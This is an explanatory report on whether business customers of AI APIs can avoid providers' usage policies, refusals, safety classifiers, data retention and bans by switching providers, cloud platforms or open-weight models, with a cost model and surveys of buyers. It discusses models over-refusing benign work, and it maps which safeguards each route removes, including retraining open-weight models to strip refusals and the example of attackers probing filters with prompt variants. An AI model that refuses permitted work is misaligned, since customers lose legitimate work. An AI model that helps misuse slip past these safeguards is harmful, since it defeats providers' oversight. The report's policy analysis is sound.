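# Whether API customers can escape AI providers' usage policies and safety restrictions by switching

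## How providers restrict API customers, and when leaving pays

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their AI models through an application programming interface, or API. The customer's software sends text, images or files to the provider's servers, which run the model and return an answer. The provider charges for each unit of text read and written. A bank might use an API to summarise loan files, and a software firm might use one to build a coding assistant that it sells to its own customers. Neither customer has a copy of the model, so the provider can attach conditions to every request. It publishes a usage policy (written rules on what customers and their users may do with its models) and enforces it with technical blocks, monitoring and bans.

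Some customers find that these restrictions block harmless work, while others want help with the work the rules are meant to prevent. Both may try another provider, but how much freedom they gain depends on the new provider's restrictions and on what the move costs.

### One request through the layers

A security company might build software that uses Claude, Anthropic's family of models, to read a suspicious file and explain what it does. Before using the API, the company must accept a contract that includes Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which applies to both the company and its end users. The policy forbids creating malware or exploiting systems without the owner's authorisation. It allows security research on systems that the customer owns or has permission to test, so this request is within the rules. OpenAI's services agreement likewise makes business customers responsible for what their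 end users do.

Some contract terms make leaving harder. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective from 20 November, require platforms to get the company's approval before giving third parties direct access to its models, which limits resellers' ability to offer looser rules. Contracts also restrict customers from training their own replacement on a provider's outputs. OpenAI bars customers from using its models' outputs to train substitutes for them, and Anthropic bars training on Claude's outputs without authorisation.

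The request then reaches the model, which may decline it. Developers train models to decline certain requests, and this tendency is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training produces. In this report, a refusal means that a model or filter declined a request, harmful or not. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) tested material that should be inoffensive. At regular intervals, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek to repeat Wikipedia passages on 421 social issues, and ran the same passages through OpenAI's separate moderation filter. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%. DeepSeek's model often refused topics that are sensitive in China, which OpenAI's systems allowed. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing far more text about Israel, and OpenAI did not announce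 a change.

The percentages are a poor guide to what a business would encounter today, because those models are now old and repeating an encyclopaedia is an unusual task. The differences between suppliers are more useful. A customer who switches will still face refusals, but of different requests, and what the new model refuses can also change without notice.

A safety classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as risky. Anthropic distinguishes these blocks from refusals by the model itself, although both reach the customer's software under the same label. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the software receives a successful response whose stop reason is "refusal", usually with a category: cyber, biology, development of competing AI models, extraction of the model's reasoning, or a catch-all for general harms.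 If the classifier blocks a request before the model writes anything, the content is empty, and a program that checks only for error codes will treat the request as completed.

The security company has a fair chance of being blocked this way. Anthropic warns that benign security work can trigger the cyber category. A harmless request that is blocked, whether by mistake or out of deliberate caution, is a false positive. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the classifiers also check everything the model reads, including files and web results, so the suspicious file can trigger one even if the company's question is worded innocently. Anthropic's billing gives a rough idea of which categories produce more false positives. It charges for biology, competing-model and reasoning-extraction refusals even when the customer gets no output, saying it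 measures few false positives there, but it does not charge for cyber or general-harms refusals. Once blocked, the company can configure a fallback, which sends the blocked request to a less capable Claude model, or apply for verified access, which loosens the restrictions after Anthropic has checked its identity and purpose.

Even when a request goes through, the provider may keep a copy, because some misuse can't be detected from any single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) makes a similar case and adds the example of attackers who coordinate across accounts. OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days by default. Approved customers can get zero data retention,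 a contract term under which the provider does not store their prompts and outputs, but OpenAI reserves the right to exclude particular models from it for particular customers.

Anthropic's data retention rules depend on how capable the model is. According to *Covered Models*, Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs for at least 30 days on its strongest models, the Claude Fable and Claude Mythos lines, while older Claude models stay on each customer's existing terms. For a firm with strict confidentiality duties, the 30-day retention can be the most restrictive layer, even if the model never refuses a request. Anthropic is offering eligible customers zero data retention on the Fable models for a transitional period, but its usage policy, classifiers and enforcement still apply to those customers.

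The last kind of restriction is misuse enforcement, in which providers monitor accounts and warn, suspend or ban those that break the policy. Anthropic may warn a customer, slow or limit its access, suspend it or end it, but states that triggering a classifier block does not in itself indicate a violation. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts for July to December 2025, but does not separate API customers from people using the chat apps, so it gives no ban rate for businesses. A ban affects a customer's decision to switch differently from a classifier block, because it stops all of the customer's tasks with that provider rather than only some.

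### Which layers a change of supplier removes

Many companies buy access to models through a cloud platform rather than directly from the developer. Platforms such as Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry offer models from several developers on one account. A customer trying to escape a restriction can buy the same model through one of these platforms, switch to another provider's hosted model, or use an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone with suitable hardware can download and run.

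| Layer | Same model, through a cloud platform | Another provider's hosted model | Open-weight model the customer runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract and usage policy | Developer's policy, plus the cloud company's terms | New provider's policy | The model's licence and the law |
| Trained refusals | Unchanged | A different pattern | Present at download, but the customer can retrain the model |
| Safety classifiers | Developer's remain; the cloud company may add its own | New provider's | None, unless the customer installs one |
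| Data retention | Depends on the model; the cloud company may hold the logs | Depends on the model and the platform | The customer's choice |
| Account enforcement | Cloud company can suspend access | New provider's | None |

The switch in the first column offers the least escape. Anthropic applies its usage policy to customers who come through cloud platforms and authorised resellers, and Google Cloud places its Claude customers under Anthropic's commercial terms. The classifiers still apply too. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, publishes a sample response for developers in which Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock refuses a cyber request, with the explanation that the request was blocked under Anthropic's policy.

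Enforcement can have more serious consequences on a cloud platform. According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS checks for breaches of the model developers' terms as well as its own, and may suspend a customer's access to one model or to all of Bedrock. Google Cloud reserves the right to cut off its cloud services, which the customer may also be using for much other work. Microsoft applies its own content filter to the models it sells directly, except audio models. Every customer can adjust the filter's sensitivity, but Microsoft must approve turning it off, and it accepts applications only from customers managed by one of its account teams or enrolled in an eligible programme.

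Retention varies more, so changing models can help. On Bedrock, AWS stores all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days unless the customer has an exemption. For most OpenAI models, it stores only traffic that a classifier has flagged, and it exempts gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models. A Bedrock customer who objects to retention therefore gains something by moving from Fable to a GPT model, and more by moving to gpt-oss. Moving from Fable to a GPT model may not help on Google Cloud, which logs every prompt and response for 30 days on both the Claude Fable line and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna lines, with exemptions only if the model's developer agrees.

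Cloud platforms also differ in who can see the logs. Under AWS's *Data retention* terms, Amazon's staff may review Fable traffic, but Amazon does not pass it to Anthropic. Google and Anthropic give conflicting accounts of Google's platform. Google Cloud tells customers that they must share Fable 5 data with Anthropic, whereas Anthropic has described the retained data as staying in Google's cloud. A customer with confidentiality duties would want written confirmation of which account is correct.

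Customers can also avoid the retention rule more simply, without leaving Anthropic. AWS confirms that Claude Opus 4.8 runs on Bedrock with nothing stored, so a customer can switch to that older model if they accept its lower capability.

Running an open-weight model on the customer's own hardware removes the most restrictions. No outside company checks or logs the requests or can close the account, and the developer's only remaining safeguards are those it trained into the model. In exchange, the customer takes on the hardware and security work, usually accepts a weaker model, and becomes the only party able to notice when its users do harm. Renting an open-weight model from a cloud provider removes only some of the restrictions. AWS stores no gpt-oss traffic under its abuse-detection rules for OpenAI models, but its terms and its automated checks for images of child sexual abuse still apply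 on Bedrock.

### What a move costs

Switching cost means everything a customer spends or loses by moving work to another model, beyond the new model's price. Prompts that a team has tuned to one model may work less well on another, and the team has to test them on real cases to find out which ones fail. Even moving between two Claude models can take engineering work. According to Anthropic, the customer has to rebuild stored context, the new model cannot read records of earlier reasoning, and the API rejects requests that use features the new model lacks. Another company's API is likely to differ in more ways. The customer's security department also has to approve the supplier. Gregor Beuster, an engineer whom InfoQ (2026) quoted on the arrival of Claude in Microsoft's European cloud, expected German companies to balk at Anthropic's role as operator, and thought OpenAI's models, which Microsoft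 runs itself, would be much easier to get approved. This is one engineer's view, but it shows how approval can favour a supplier for reasons unrelated to the model. Finally, the customer needs new contracts. A hospital, for example, needs an agreement on patient data with the new supplier before it can send any records.

A partial exit, in which the customer sends only the blocked tasks to another model, takes less work than moving everything, because the team rewrites and tests only a few prompts. If a cloud platform offers both models on one account, some of the approval and contract work may already be done.

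### When leaving pays

Simple algebra shows which way of leaving a customer should prefer. Let V be the monthly value the customer would get from the model, after paying for it, if the provider blocked nothing. The provider blocks a share b of that value. A substitute delivers a fraction q of the original's quality, and moving everything to it costs C a month, including the added risk and any one-off expenses, spread over the months in which the customer expects to benefit.

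A customer who stays gets (1 − b)V. One who leaves entirely gets qV − C. Leaving is better than staying when qV − C > (1 − b)V, which rearranges to

b > (1 − q) + C/V.

A full switch is worthwhile only when the blocked share exceeds the quality lost across all the customer's work plus the cost of moving as a share of the value. In a partial exit, the customer keeps (1 − b)V from the original provider, recovers qbV on the blocked tasks, and pays a much smaller routing cost c. This is better than staying when qbV > c.

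The following numbers are purely illustrative. Let V be $100,000, q be 0.9, C be $7,000 and c be $1,000, with 3% of the work blocked. Full exit needs b above 10% plus 7%, or 17%, so the customer does not leave. Routing the blocked tasks elsewhere recovers 0.9 × 3% × $100,000 = $2,700 for an outlay of $1,000, so it does that. With the other values fixed, the monthly results at different blocked shares are these:

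| Share blocked (b) | Stay | Full exit | Partial exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $99,000 | $83,000 | $98,900 |
| 3% | $97,000 | $83,000 | $98,700 |
| 17% | $83,000 | $83,000 | $97,300 |
| 25% | $75,000 | $83,000 | $96,500 |

Partial exit starts to pay at a blocked share of about 1.1%. Full exit becomes better than staying at 17%, but partial exit remains better than both. Its advantage over full exit is (1 − q)(1 − b)V + (C − c), which is positive for any numbers where the substitute is worse and routing a few tasks costs less than moving everything. Under those conditions, a customer who can split its work has no financial reason to leave completely because of blocked tasks.

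Full exit makes sense when the customer cannot split its work between providers, or when the substitute is enough better for the unblocked work to cover the extra cost of moving it. An equally good substitute is not enough, because moving everything costs more than routing a few tasks elsewhere. A ban makes splitting impossible, since b is then 100% and the customer must move everything or stop. A retention rule does the same to a firm that may not let outsiders store any of its data. Because V is net of the model's price, a cheap substitute can push q above 1. If it is cheap enough to repay the cost of moving, the customer would gain by leaving even if the provider blocked nothing.

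The hardest part of using the rule is estimating b, which varies enormously between customers. A firm that summarises loan files may never trigger a classifier block. For a drug developer, b could be most of the work. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* advises against using Fable 5 and 5.1 for professional biology research, because the safeguards catch a large fraction of queries that could serve either medicine or weapons.

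Counting blocked requests can also lead a customer to underestimate how many jobs fail. Suppose a job takes ten requests, a single block ruins it, and each request independently has a 3% chance of being blocked. About 26% of jobs then fail (1 − 0.97¹⁰). In practice, blocks cluster in certain kinds of work, so the true failure rate would usually be between 3% and 26%.

The rule leaves out several things that customers care about, including anger and uncertainty about future rules. A company that feels its supplier has treated it as a suspect may leave even at a loss. Uncertainty is easier to quantify. A customer with no blocked tasks might see a 2% chance each month of losing access for that month. A tested substitute for the whole load would save it 0.9 × 2% × $100,000 = $1,800 a month on average, so paying $1,000 to keep one ready is reasonable. The break-even chance is about 1.1%, the same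 figure as for blocked work, because the expected loss is the same in either case. Fear of a cut-off can therefore lead a customer to set up a second supplier before the provider has refused any of its requests, though a substitute for everything would cost more to maintain than one for a few tasks.

Legal risk can favor staying or leaving. If a provider stores prompts for thirty days, a customer may breach promises to its own clients, and then no value of V makes staying acceptable. But a customer who moves blocked work to a less restrictive model gives up a check that might have caught a harmful use, and may have to explain that decision to a regulator or court if something goes wrong. That risk belongs in C or c and is hard to estimate in advance.

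## The case that customers can leave

A provider's restrictions apply only to the customers who stay. If leaving is easy, a provider that adopts a strict rule loses business, and its former customers do the forbidden work with someone else's model. Several well-known figures in business and AI research argued parts of this case in the summer of 2026. Their combined argument runs as follows.

Models are close substitutes for most tasks. Around June 2026 the Chinese developer Zhipu AI released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that it performed nearly as well as the top Anthropic and OpenAI models on several benchmarks. A firm that summarises loan files probably doesn't need the highest-scoring model, so it has several to choose from.

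Customers can also build their applications so that the model is replaceable. In IT Brew's *Should companies plan to switch AI models?*, Joanna Chen, the security chief of the software company Dashlane, recommended infrastructure that lets a team switch models, and said companies need to know which data flows where. The article also mentioned mixing frontier, older and open-weight models, some in the cloud and some on the company's own machines. A company that has done this has already finished much of the work of switching, so its next move takes little effort.

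A customer also does not have to move all of its work. If its main supplier blocks only a few tasks, it can send those elsewhere and keep the supplier for the rest, which is easier than switching completely.

Finally, nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. A provider can retrain or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, and a government can order it to, but copies on other people's hardware keep working. Even if every hosted provider adopted the same strict rule, anyone with suitable hardware could still use the best downloadable model for anything it can do. Those providers would lose revenue while the prohibited use continued, possibly without any monitoring.

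### Who argues it

Two events in June 2026 drew attention to the argument. First, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with limits on using it to build competing language models and mandatory 30-day data retention. Then the US government restricted foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by taking both models offline for everyone rather than trying to screen its users.

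Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team and the education company DeepLearning.AI, responded in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* (2026). He called Anthropic's limit on competing models a "raw demonstration of power". He wrote that sudden rule changes had made developers doubt that it was stable to build on any one proprietary provider, and that businesses and governments were hurrying to secure AI "that no one else can terminate".

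Ng returned to the subject in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), after Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to analyse an attack that a hosted model had refused to examine. He argued that open models make cyber defence easier. He also approvingly quoted David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who saw no reason to limit American models "on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue".

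Alex Karp, the chief executive of the data-analysis company Palantir, attacked AI developers in a CNBC interview in July. According to Axios' *The revolt against U.S. AI labs*, he said that other chief executives were telling him they got "no value" from enterprise AI tools, and that the developers charged too much. He also complained that developers called their models dangerous without making clear how they would protect customers' intellectual property. Sacks publicly backed him. Karp has a commercial interest in criticizing the developers, since Palantir competes with OpenAI and Anthropic to be the platform through which companies and governments use AI.

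Oren Michels, who runs Barndoor AI, told Dawn that a year and a half earlier a large company might have bought from Anthropic or from OpenAI, but now "no one buys only one". That is one executive's impression, though it fits the advice that Chen and others were giving.

### Three claims in one argument

These speakers conflate the claims that being able to switch providers protects customers from arbitrary rules, that it makes safety rules futile, and that it is good business. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

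Ng mainly wants protection from arbitrary rules, a reasonable concern because providers keep wide discretion. Anthropic's old policy allowed it to suspend customers if it learned of a violation. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that the version in force since 12 November lets it act on suspicion, although it also adds warnings as a milder response. OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else. Having a second supplier protects customers well against such decisions. If two suppliers each had a 2% chance of cutting a customer off in a given month, and the two events were independent, the customer would lose both in only 0.04% of months.

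The June shutdown is a reason to doubt that they are independent. The government ordered it for reasons unrelated to Anthropic's usage policy. Shortly afterwards, Dawn reported, OpenAI accepted government vetting of each buyer of GPT-5.6, its latest model at the time. A customer who had planned to fall back on OpenAI's best model could have lost access to both companies' strongest systems within weeks. An open-weight model on the customer's own hardware would have been a safer fallback, because neither the developer nor the government could have switched it off.

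Sacks's remark supports the claim that safety rules are futile because customers can switch models. He has a point about any task that a freely available model does equally well, since blocking it on one company's model inconveniences customers and prevents little misuse. But his wording covers only tasks the Chinese models can handle. Where they do a task badly, the American restriction still denies misusers a better model.

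Ng supports some safety rules. He thought Fable 5's limits on hacking and biological weapons seemed well justified, and he wants models to refuse detailed directions for self-harm and requests for clearly criminal acts. But he is also enthusiastic about open weights, and a user who can retrain a model can remove the refusals he approves of along with the ones he dislikes. He replies that a model is like a hammer, and that people should worry more about using it responsibly than about making it safe. That leaves enforcement to employers, police and courts, and Ng does not explain how they would notice someone misusing a model in private.

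Karp's complaints mostly support the claim that leaving makes commercial sense. A company that pays too much for tools that do too little has reason to switch even if its provider blocks none of its uses.

The futility claim can also hold without the business claim, because a rule may fail to stop a use and still cost the provider very little. A customer who makes a partial exit moves only work that the provider was already refusing, so the provider loses no existing revenue. A strict rule becomes expensive when customers move their unblocked work too, and a few blocked tasks seldom justify that on their own. They could still lead to it, because a company that has approved and connected a second supplier for its blocked tasks can move other work there cheaply when prices change.

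### Cheap switching and restricted tasks

Most of the switching that these speakers cite is about money. Axios reported that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, had kept its AI costs flat by using Chinese open-weight models, and that Microsoft was considering DeepSeek's. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built its latest model on Kimi 2.5 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. These cases are good evidence that large companies can change models, but they don't show that anyone changed because of a refusal. Evidence of that would be customers with many blocked requests leaving more often than similar customers with few, or departures rising after a provider tightened a rule. The closest example in Axios's report is a developer who was using Anthropic's tools less, partly because of its chief executive's public warnings about AI, but that was a reaction to the warnings rather than to a blocked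 request.

Providers can also make switching harder. OpenAI now requires approval for services that give third parties direct access to its models, including model routers and AI gateways, according to Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026). Such services make it easy to switch between many developers' models by offering them through one connection. An application does not need approval merely because it uses a model to power its own features, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). A company that writes its own switching code for its own product is therefore probably unaffected, while one that relies on a commercial router needs that router to have OpenAI's approval.

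A larger weakness in the exit argument is that a substitute can be good enough for routine work but fail on the restricted task. In the earlier example, a customer paid $1,000 a month to send $3,000 of blocked work to a model that did it 90% as well. If that model matched the original on routine work but was only 20% as good on the blocked tasks, the customer would recover just $600 for the same $1,000 cost and be better off leaving those tasks undone. To break even, the model must be one third as good as the original on the blocked tasks, and a general benchmark score is little help in predicting whether it will be.

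Such gaps are likely in some fields. Anthropic applies its strictest controls to its most capable models in areas such as biology and hacking, where extra capability can make the work both more valuable and more dangerous. Haitham Mengad, who co-founded the AI music company Stems Labs, told Dawn that the episode had made him see open models as an alternative, but he also called Fable "game-changing" for him and compared losing it to losing a drug. Hugging Face's experience, however, shows that an open model can be good enough for a task that hosted models refuse. Customers need to test an open model on their particular task to know whether it is good enough.

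The quality gap between open-weight and proprietary models may also change. Ng wrote in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* that open-weight models had almost caught up with the best proprietary ones. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, doubted that governments would let this continue. He told Dawn that if Mythos-level models are considered risky, China will not want them to be open either. If he is right, customers could keep using existing open-weight models, but they would give up more and more quality to escape the restrictions on newer hosted models.

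### What four hosted providers forbid

A customer who switches to another hosted model exchanges one usage policy for another. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXSI show how much freedom switching can bring. SpaceXSI, long known as xAI, develops the Grok models. Elon Musk merged it into his rocket company SpaceX and announced its latest name in October, as Chu (2026) reported in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*.

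The table draws on the Anthropic and OpenAI policies that took effect in November 2026, Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which also applies to Gemini API customers, and SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026).

| Use | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Bans it without the system owner's authorisation; allows authorised security research | Bans breaching another's system and malicious cyber activity | Bans facilitating malware or disruption of others' services | Bans hacking, with no stated exception for authorised tests |
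| Political campaigning | No general ban; bans deception, impersonation and voter suppression | Bans it, along with lobbying | No general ban; bans deceptive claims about democratic processes | No general ban; bans deceptive impersonation and fake accounts |
| Sexually explicit content | Bans it, including erotic chats | No general ban; bans sexual violence, non-consensual content and anything sexualising minors | Bans content made for pornography or sexual gratification | No general ban; bans pornographic likenesses of people and anything sexualising children |

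All four companies ban malicious hacking, so a criminal who switches between them gains no new permission. Switching doesn't give a legitimate security tester much more written permission either. Anthropic's policy describes what testers may do in more detail than the other three, and a tester is more likely to leave because the classifier blocks permitted work than because of the policy itself.

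Providers' policies on campaigning and sexual content differ enough to matter. A political consultancy that OpenAI's policy excludes could switch to Claude, though Anthropic banned personalised voter targeting until 12 November. According to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*, the change permits work such as preparing voter information in different languages, but deceptive targeting and misuse of personal data are still banned. A company that sells erotic chatbots would have to avoid Anthropic and Google, but SpaceXSI's policy leaves room for such products. None of the four providers is the strictest on everything, so which one is lax depends on the customer's work.

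The policies also differ on weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI prohibit developing conventional weapons as well as biological, chemical and nuclear ones. SpaceXSI's policy lists only biological weapons, chemical weapons and weapons of mass destruction, though it also forbids using the service to critically harm human life. Google's policy has no separate entry for weapons and relies on broader bans on facilitating violence and illegal activity.

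In medicine, a customer could easily switch to a stricter provider by accident. Anthropic lets businesses use Claude for medical recommendations if a qualified person reviews them and the patient knows that AI was involved. OpenAI requires appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) prohibit use in clinical practice or for medical advice. A clinic that left Anthropic to avoid the review requirement would face a similar one at OpenAI and a ban on the Gemini API. The law accounts for some of this similarity. The law firm Baker Donelson, in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, noted that OpenAI's rule on professional advice mirrored one Anthropic had announced shortly before, and linked such changes to new state laws, including California's rules on AI in health care. Those laws also apply to other hosted providers that serve the same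 patients.

Ng's complaint about competing models also applies well beyond Anthropic. He asked readers to imagine Microsoft's terms barring customers from using its tools to build competing software. Such terms are already common for AI models. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* bar customers from using its services to build competing products or train competing models. Google bars using the Gemini API to develop models that compete with it, OpenAI bars using its outputs to train substitutes, and SpaceXSI bars developing anything that directly or indirectly competes with it. A start-up training a rival model would therefore gain little contractual freedom by switching among these four providers. It could, however, escape the technical block in Fable 5, which refuses such work.

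Similar policies tend to produce similar refusals, because developers train models with their policies in mind. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that many developers use human feedback in training to make policy-breaking outputs less likely. Meta used this training on Llama 2, an open-weight model, to target risks that closely matched the uses prohibited by the model's licence. Still, two companies with the same written rule can enforce it very differently. Google, for instance, lets developers choose the safety settings that suit their application, although it may review and approve the less restrictive ones.

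A customer who runs an open-weight model avoids all four policies in practice, though the model's licence may reimpose one of them. xAI released Grok 2 under a revocable licence that allows commercial use only if the customer follows the guardrails in xAI's usage policy. Revoking the licence would not delete existing copies, but a company that kept using the model would be in breach, and its lawyers would probably make it stop. Someone secretly using the same model to write malware would have no such reason to stop, so the licence restrains legitimate businesses more than the people most likely to do harm.

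## The case that reliability and trust keep customers with stricter providers

In July 2025, the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures (2025) surveyed 150 people who make technical decisions about AI at start-ups and large companies. Over the previous year, 11% had switched vendors, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider, and 23% had changed nothing. Menlo called switching "relatively easy, but increasingly rare".

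People who expect customers to stay with a strict provider think that, in the earlier switching rule, the substitute's quality (q) is lower and the cost of moving (C) is higher than the exit argument assumes. They also think some restrictions are worth money to the customer, so dropping them would make the product worse.

Anthropic's leaders are the main proponents of this view. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as saying that "businesses value trust and reliability". Daniela Amodei, the company's president, made a stronger claim in *A Conversation with Daniela Amodei, Co-Founder and President of Anthropic*, a Sixth Street podcast recorded in January 2026. She said that companies had chosen Claude because of its guardrails, and that competitors then had to offer similar ones.

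### A better model is worth some refusals

Kahn reports that Claude was winning business customers largely because it did better than its rivals at tasks those customers cared about, especially coding. Figma, which makes design software, had built many of its early AI features on OpenAI's models but chose Claude for a product that turns written instructions into working apps. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, moved some of its office software to Claude after finding it better with spreadsheets and presentations.

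The drug company Novo Nordisk compared many models before building a system around Claude to compile clinical trial reports. It told Kahn that the work now takes 10 to 15 minutes instead of 12 to 15 weeks. But those figures compare the new system with the old process, and a rival model might have saved nearly as much time.

A small lead in reliability can matter a lot when a model does a long job on its own. Suppose a job takes 50 steps, any failed step ruins it, and steps fail independently. A model that gets 99% of steps right finishes about 61% of jobs, while one that gets 98% right finishes about 36%. The weaker model therefore finishes only about 60% as many jobs. By the earlier rule, a customer would tolerate blocks on up to 40% of its work before switching entirely to the weaker model, even if switching took no money or effort.

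Refusals compound in the same way. If the stronger model's provider also blocks 1% of steps at random, the share of steps that succeed falls to about 98% (0.99 × 0.99) and the advantage disappears. Real blocks cluster in certain fields, so a firm doing ordinary coding would keep nearly all of the advantage, while a security firm might lose all of it.

Capability is also a better argument against full exit than against partial exit. Figma kept using OpenAI and Google models for other features, and using several providers is now normal. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) found that 81% of the large companies surveyed were using or testing three or more model families. Such a company may not need a new supplier to make a partial exit.

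### Restrictions that customers want

Daniela Amodei told an audience at Stanford that most businesses are risk-averse and don't want AI that is "super unpredictable or unreliable" (McDowell, 2026). A bank with a chatbot on its website, for example, wants the model to refuse when someone tries to make it insult customers or reveal confidential information. Nick Johnston, who works on technology partnerships at the software company Salesforce, told Kahn that Salesforce's customers in finance and health care had pushed it towards Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure.

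In both cases the restriction mainly limits people other than the customer. The bank wants limits on what the public can do with its chatbot. But the same classifier can also stop a security company's own analysts from getting a file examined, and that company has much less reason to value it.

The bank could also buy a laxer model and add its own filter. It would have to build, test and maintain the filter, but it could choose exactly what to block. A provider's built-in restrictions are therefore most valuable to companies that lack the staff or desire to do this themselves.

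Anthropic's leaders have acknowledged limits to the argument. At Stanford, Daniela Amodei said that safety and business had been fully aligned "until pretty recently". She described a newer tension over timing, because customers wanted the Mythos models before Anthropic was confident it could release them safely. In February 2026, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic faced enormous commercial pressure and made it "even harder for ourselves" with its safety work (Fortune, 2026). His remark is difficult to reconcile with the idea that safety work pays for itself.

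### Does refusal training improve obedience?

Another argument is that training a model to refuse harmful requests also makes it more reliable at harmless ones. Anthropic trains Claude on a written set of principles, a method called constitutional AI. In the January podcast, Daniela Amodei said this had improved Claude's overall intelligence and capability as well as the ethics of its answers.

This is plausible for at least one kind of reliability. A bank may instruct its chatbot never to discuss other people's accounts, and a user may then spend twenty messages trying to get it to do so. The model has to keep following the bank's rule, much as it has to keep refusing a user who repeatedly asks for malware. Training a model to refuse persistent harmful requests could therefore also help it follow a customer's instructions, and vice versa.

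But the evidence she offered is weak. When the interviewer asked how Anthropic knew that the method worked, she mentioned comparisons with competitors and a set of benchmarks that she called "pretty outdated". Claude differs from its competitors in size, data and much else, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of one training method. A better test would be to train the same model with and without the refusal training and compare how well the two versions follow harmless instructions.

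Even a positive result would justify only the refusals that come from the model itself, since Anthropic could loosen its safety classifiers without retraining Claude. Customers also see false positives as a lack of reliability, because when the provider blocks a harmless request, the model hasn't done what they asked. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, described the customer's test to Kahn as "Does the model do what you asked it to do? Yes or no?"

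### Approval, contracts and rebuilt prompts

Large companies increasingly buy AI models the way they buy other software, with security reviews and checklists. *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also found that switching had become harder as companies gave models longer tasks. A change at one step can affect every later step, so the company has to test the whole process again. One executive said that "all the prompts have been tuned for OpenAI" and that changing models could take a lot of engineering time.

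These obstacles protect whichever supplier the customer approved first, whether or not it is strict. In the January 2026 survey, 65% of companies said they preferred established suppliers where possible, citing trust, integration with existing systems and simpler procurement. But that finding was about AI applications, a market in which Microsoft led, and it is weak evidence about Anthropic. OpenAI also benefits from having arrived early. Many of its customers were still running older models because they worked well enough.

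Approval requirements are more effective at keeping out unfamiliar suppliers, some of which are also the most permissive. In mid-2025, Menlo reported that companies were reluctant to use APIs from Chinese developers, and that the share of AI work running on open-source models had fallen from 19% to 13% in six months. It estimated that these models were nine to twelve months behind the best closed ones. The gap has since narrowed, and companies such as Coinbase have adopted Chinese open-weight models.

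Approval is also a one-time obstacle, and most of the companies in the January 2026 survey had probably cleared it for several suppliers already.

### What surveys of buyers found

Investors in AI companies ran the main surveys of business customers. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and Wang and her co-authors work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) covers individual users of chat apps. Three independent researchers ran that survey, recruiting respondents mainly through Reddit and professional networks.

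| Survey | Respondents | Surveyor's stake | Who led | Main reasons for choosing a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, spring 2025 | 100 chief information officers | Invests in OpenAI | OpenAI | Differences in performance by task; security and cost gaining weight |
| Menlo Ventures, summer 2025 | 150 technical decision-makers, including at start-ups | Invests in Anthropic | Anthropic, with 32% of use to OpenAI's 25% | Performance, ahead of price |
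| Awan and colleagues, late 2025 | 388 responses from chat users | None stated | ChatGPT | Claude for answer quality, Grok for content policy |
| Wang and colleagues, January 2026 | 100 executives at large companies | Invests in OpenAI | OpenAI, in use at 78% of companies to Anthropic's 44% | Capability gains, especially in coding and data analysis |

Each investor found that the company it had invested in was ahead. Both could be right, because they measured different things. Menlo estimated each provider's share of the AI work that companies, including start-ups, were running. Andreessen Horowitz counted how many large companies used each provider at all, so a company that used both providers was counted once for each.

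The surveys consistently show that performance matters a great deal to customers, but they contain much less evidence that customers choose a provider because of its strict rules. The figure that best supports this idea comes from an older Menlo survey, quoted by Willison (2024). Organisations moving to a new model cited "security and safety considerations" most often (46%), just ahead of price (44%) and performance (42%). However, that category combines protection from hackers with restrictions on harmful answers, so a company could select it while caring only about protection from hackers.

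Awan and colleagues asked about content policy separately, so their survey addresses the question more directly. Their respondents tended to choose Claude for the quality of its answers, while Grok's distinctive attraction was its content policy. Content filtering and invented facts were the most common frustrations across all the chat apps. This is weak evidence, because only 35 respondents in the main sample used Grok and none answered as a company with a contract to consider, but it suggests that strictness is not a selling point.

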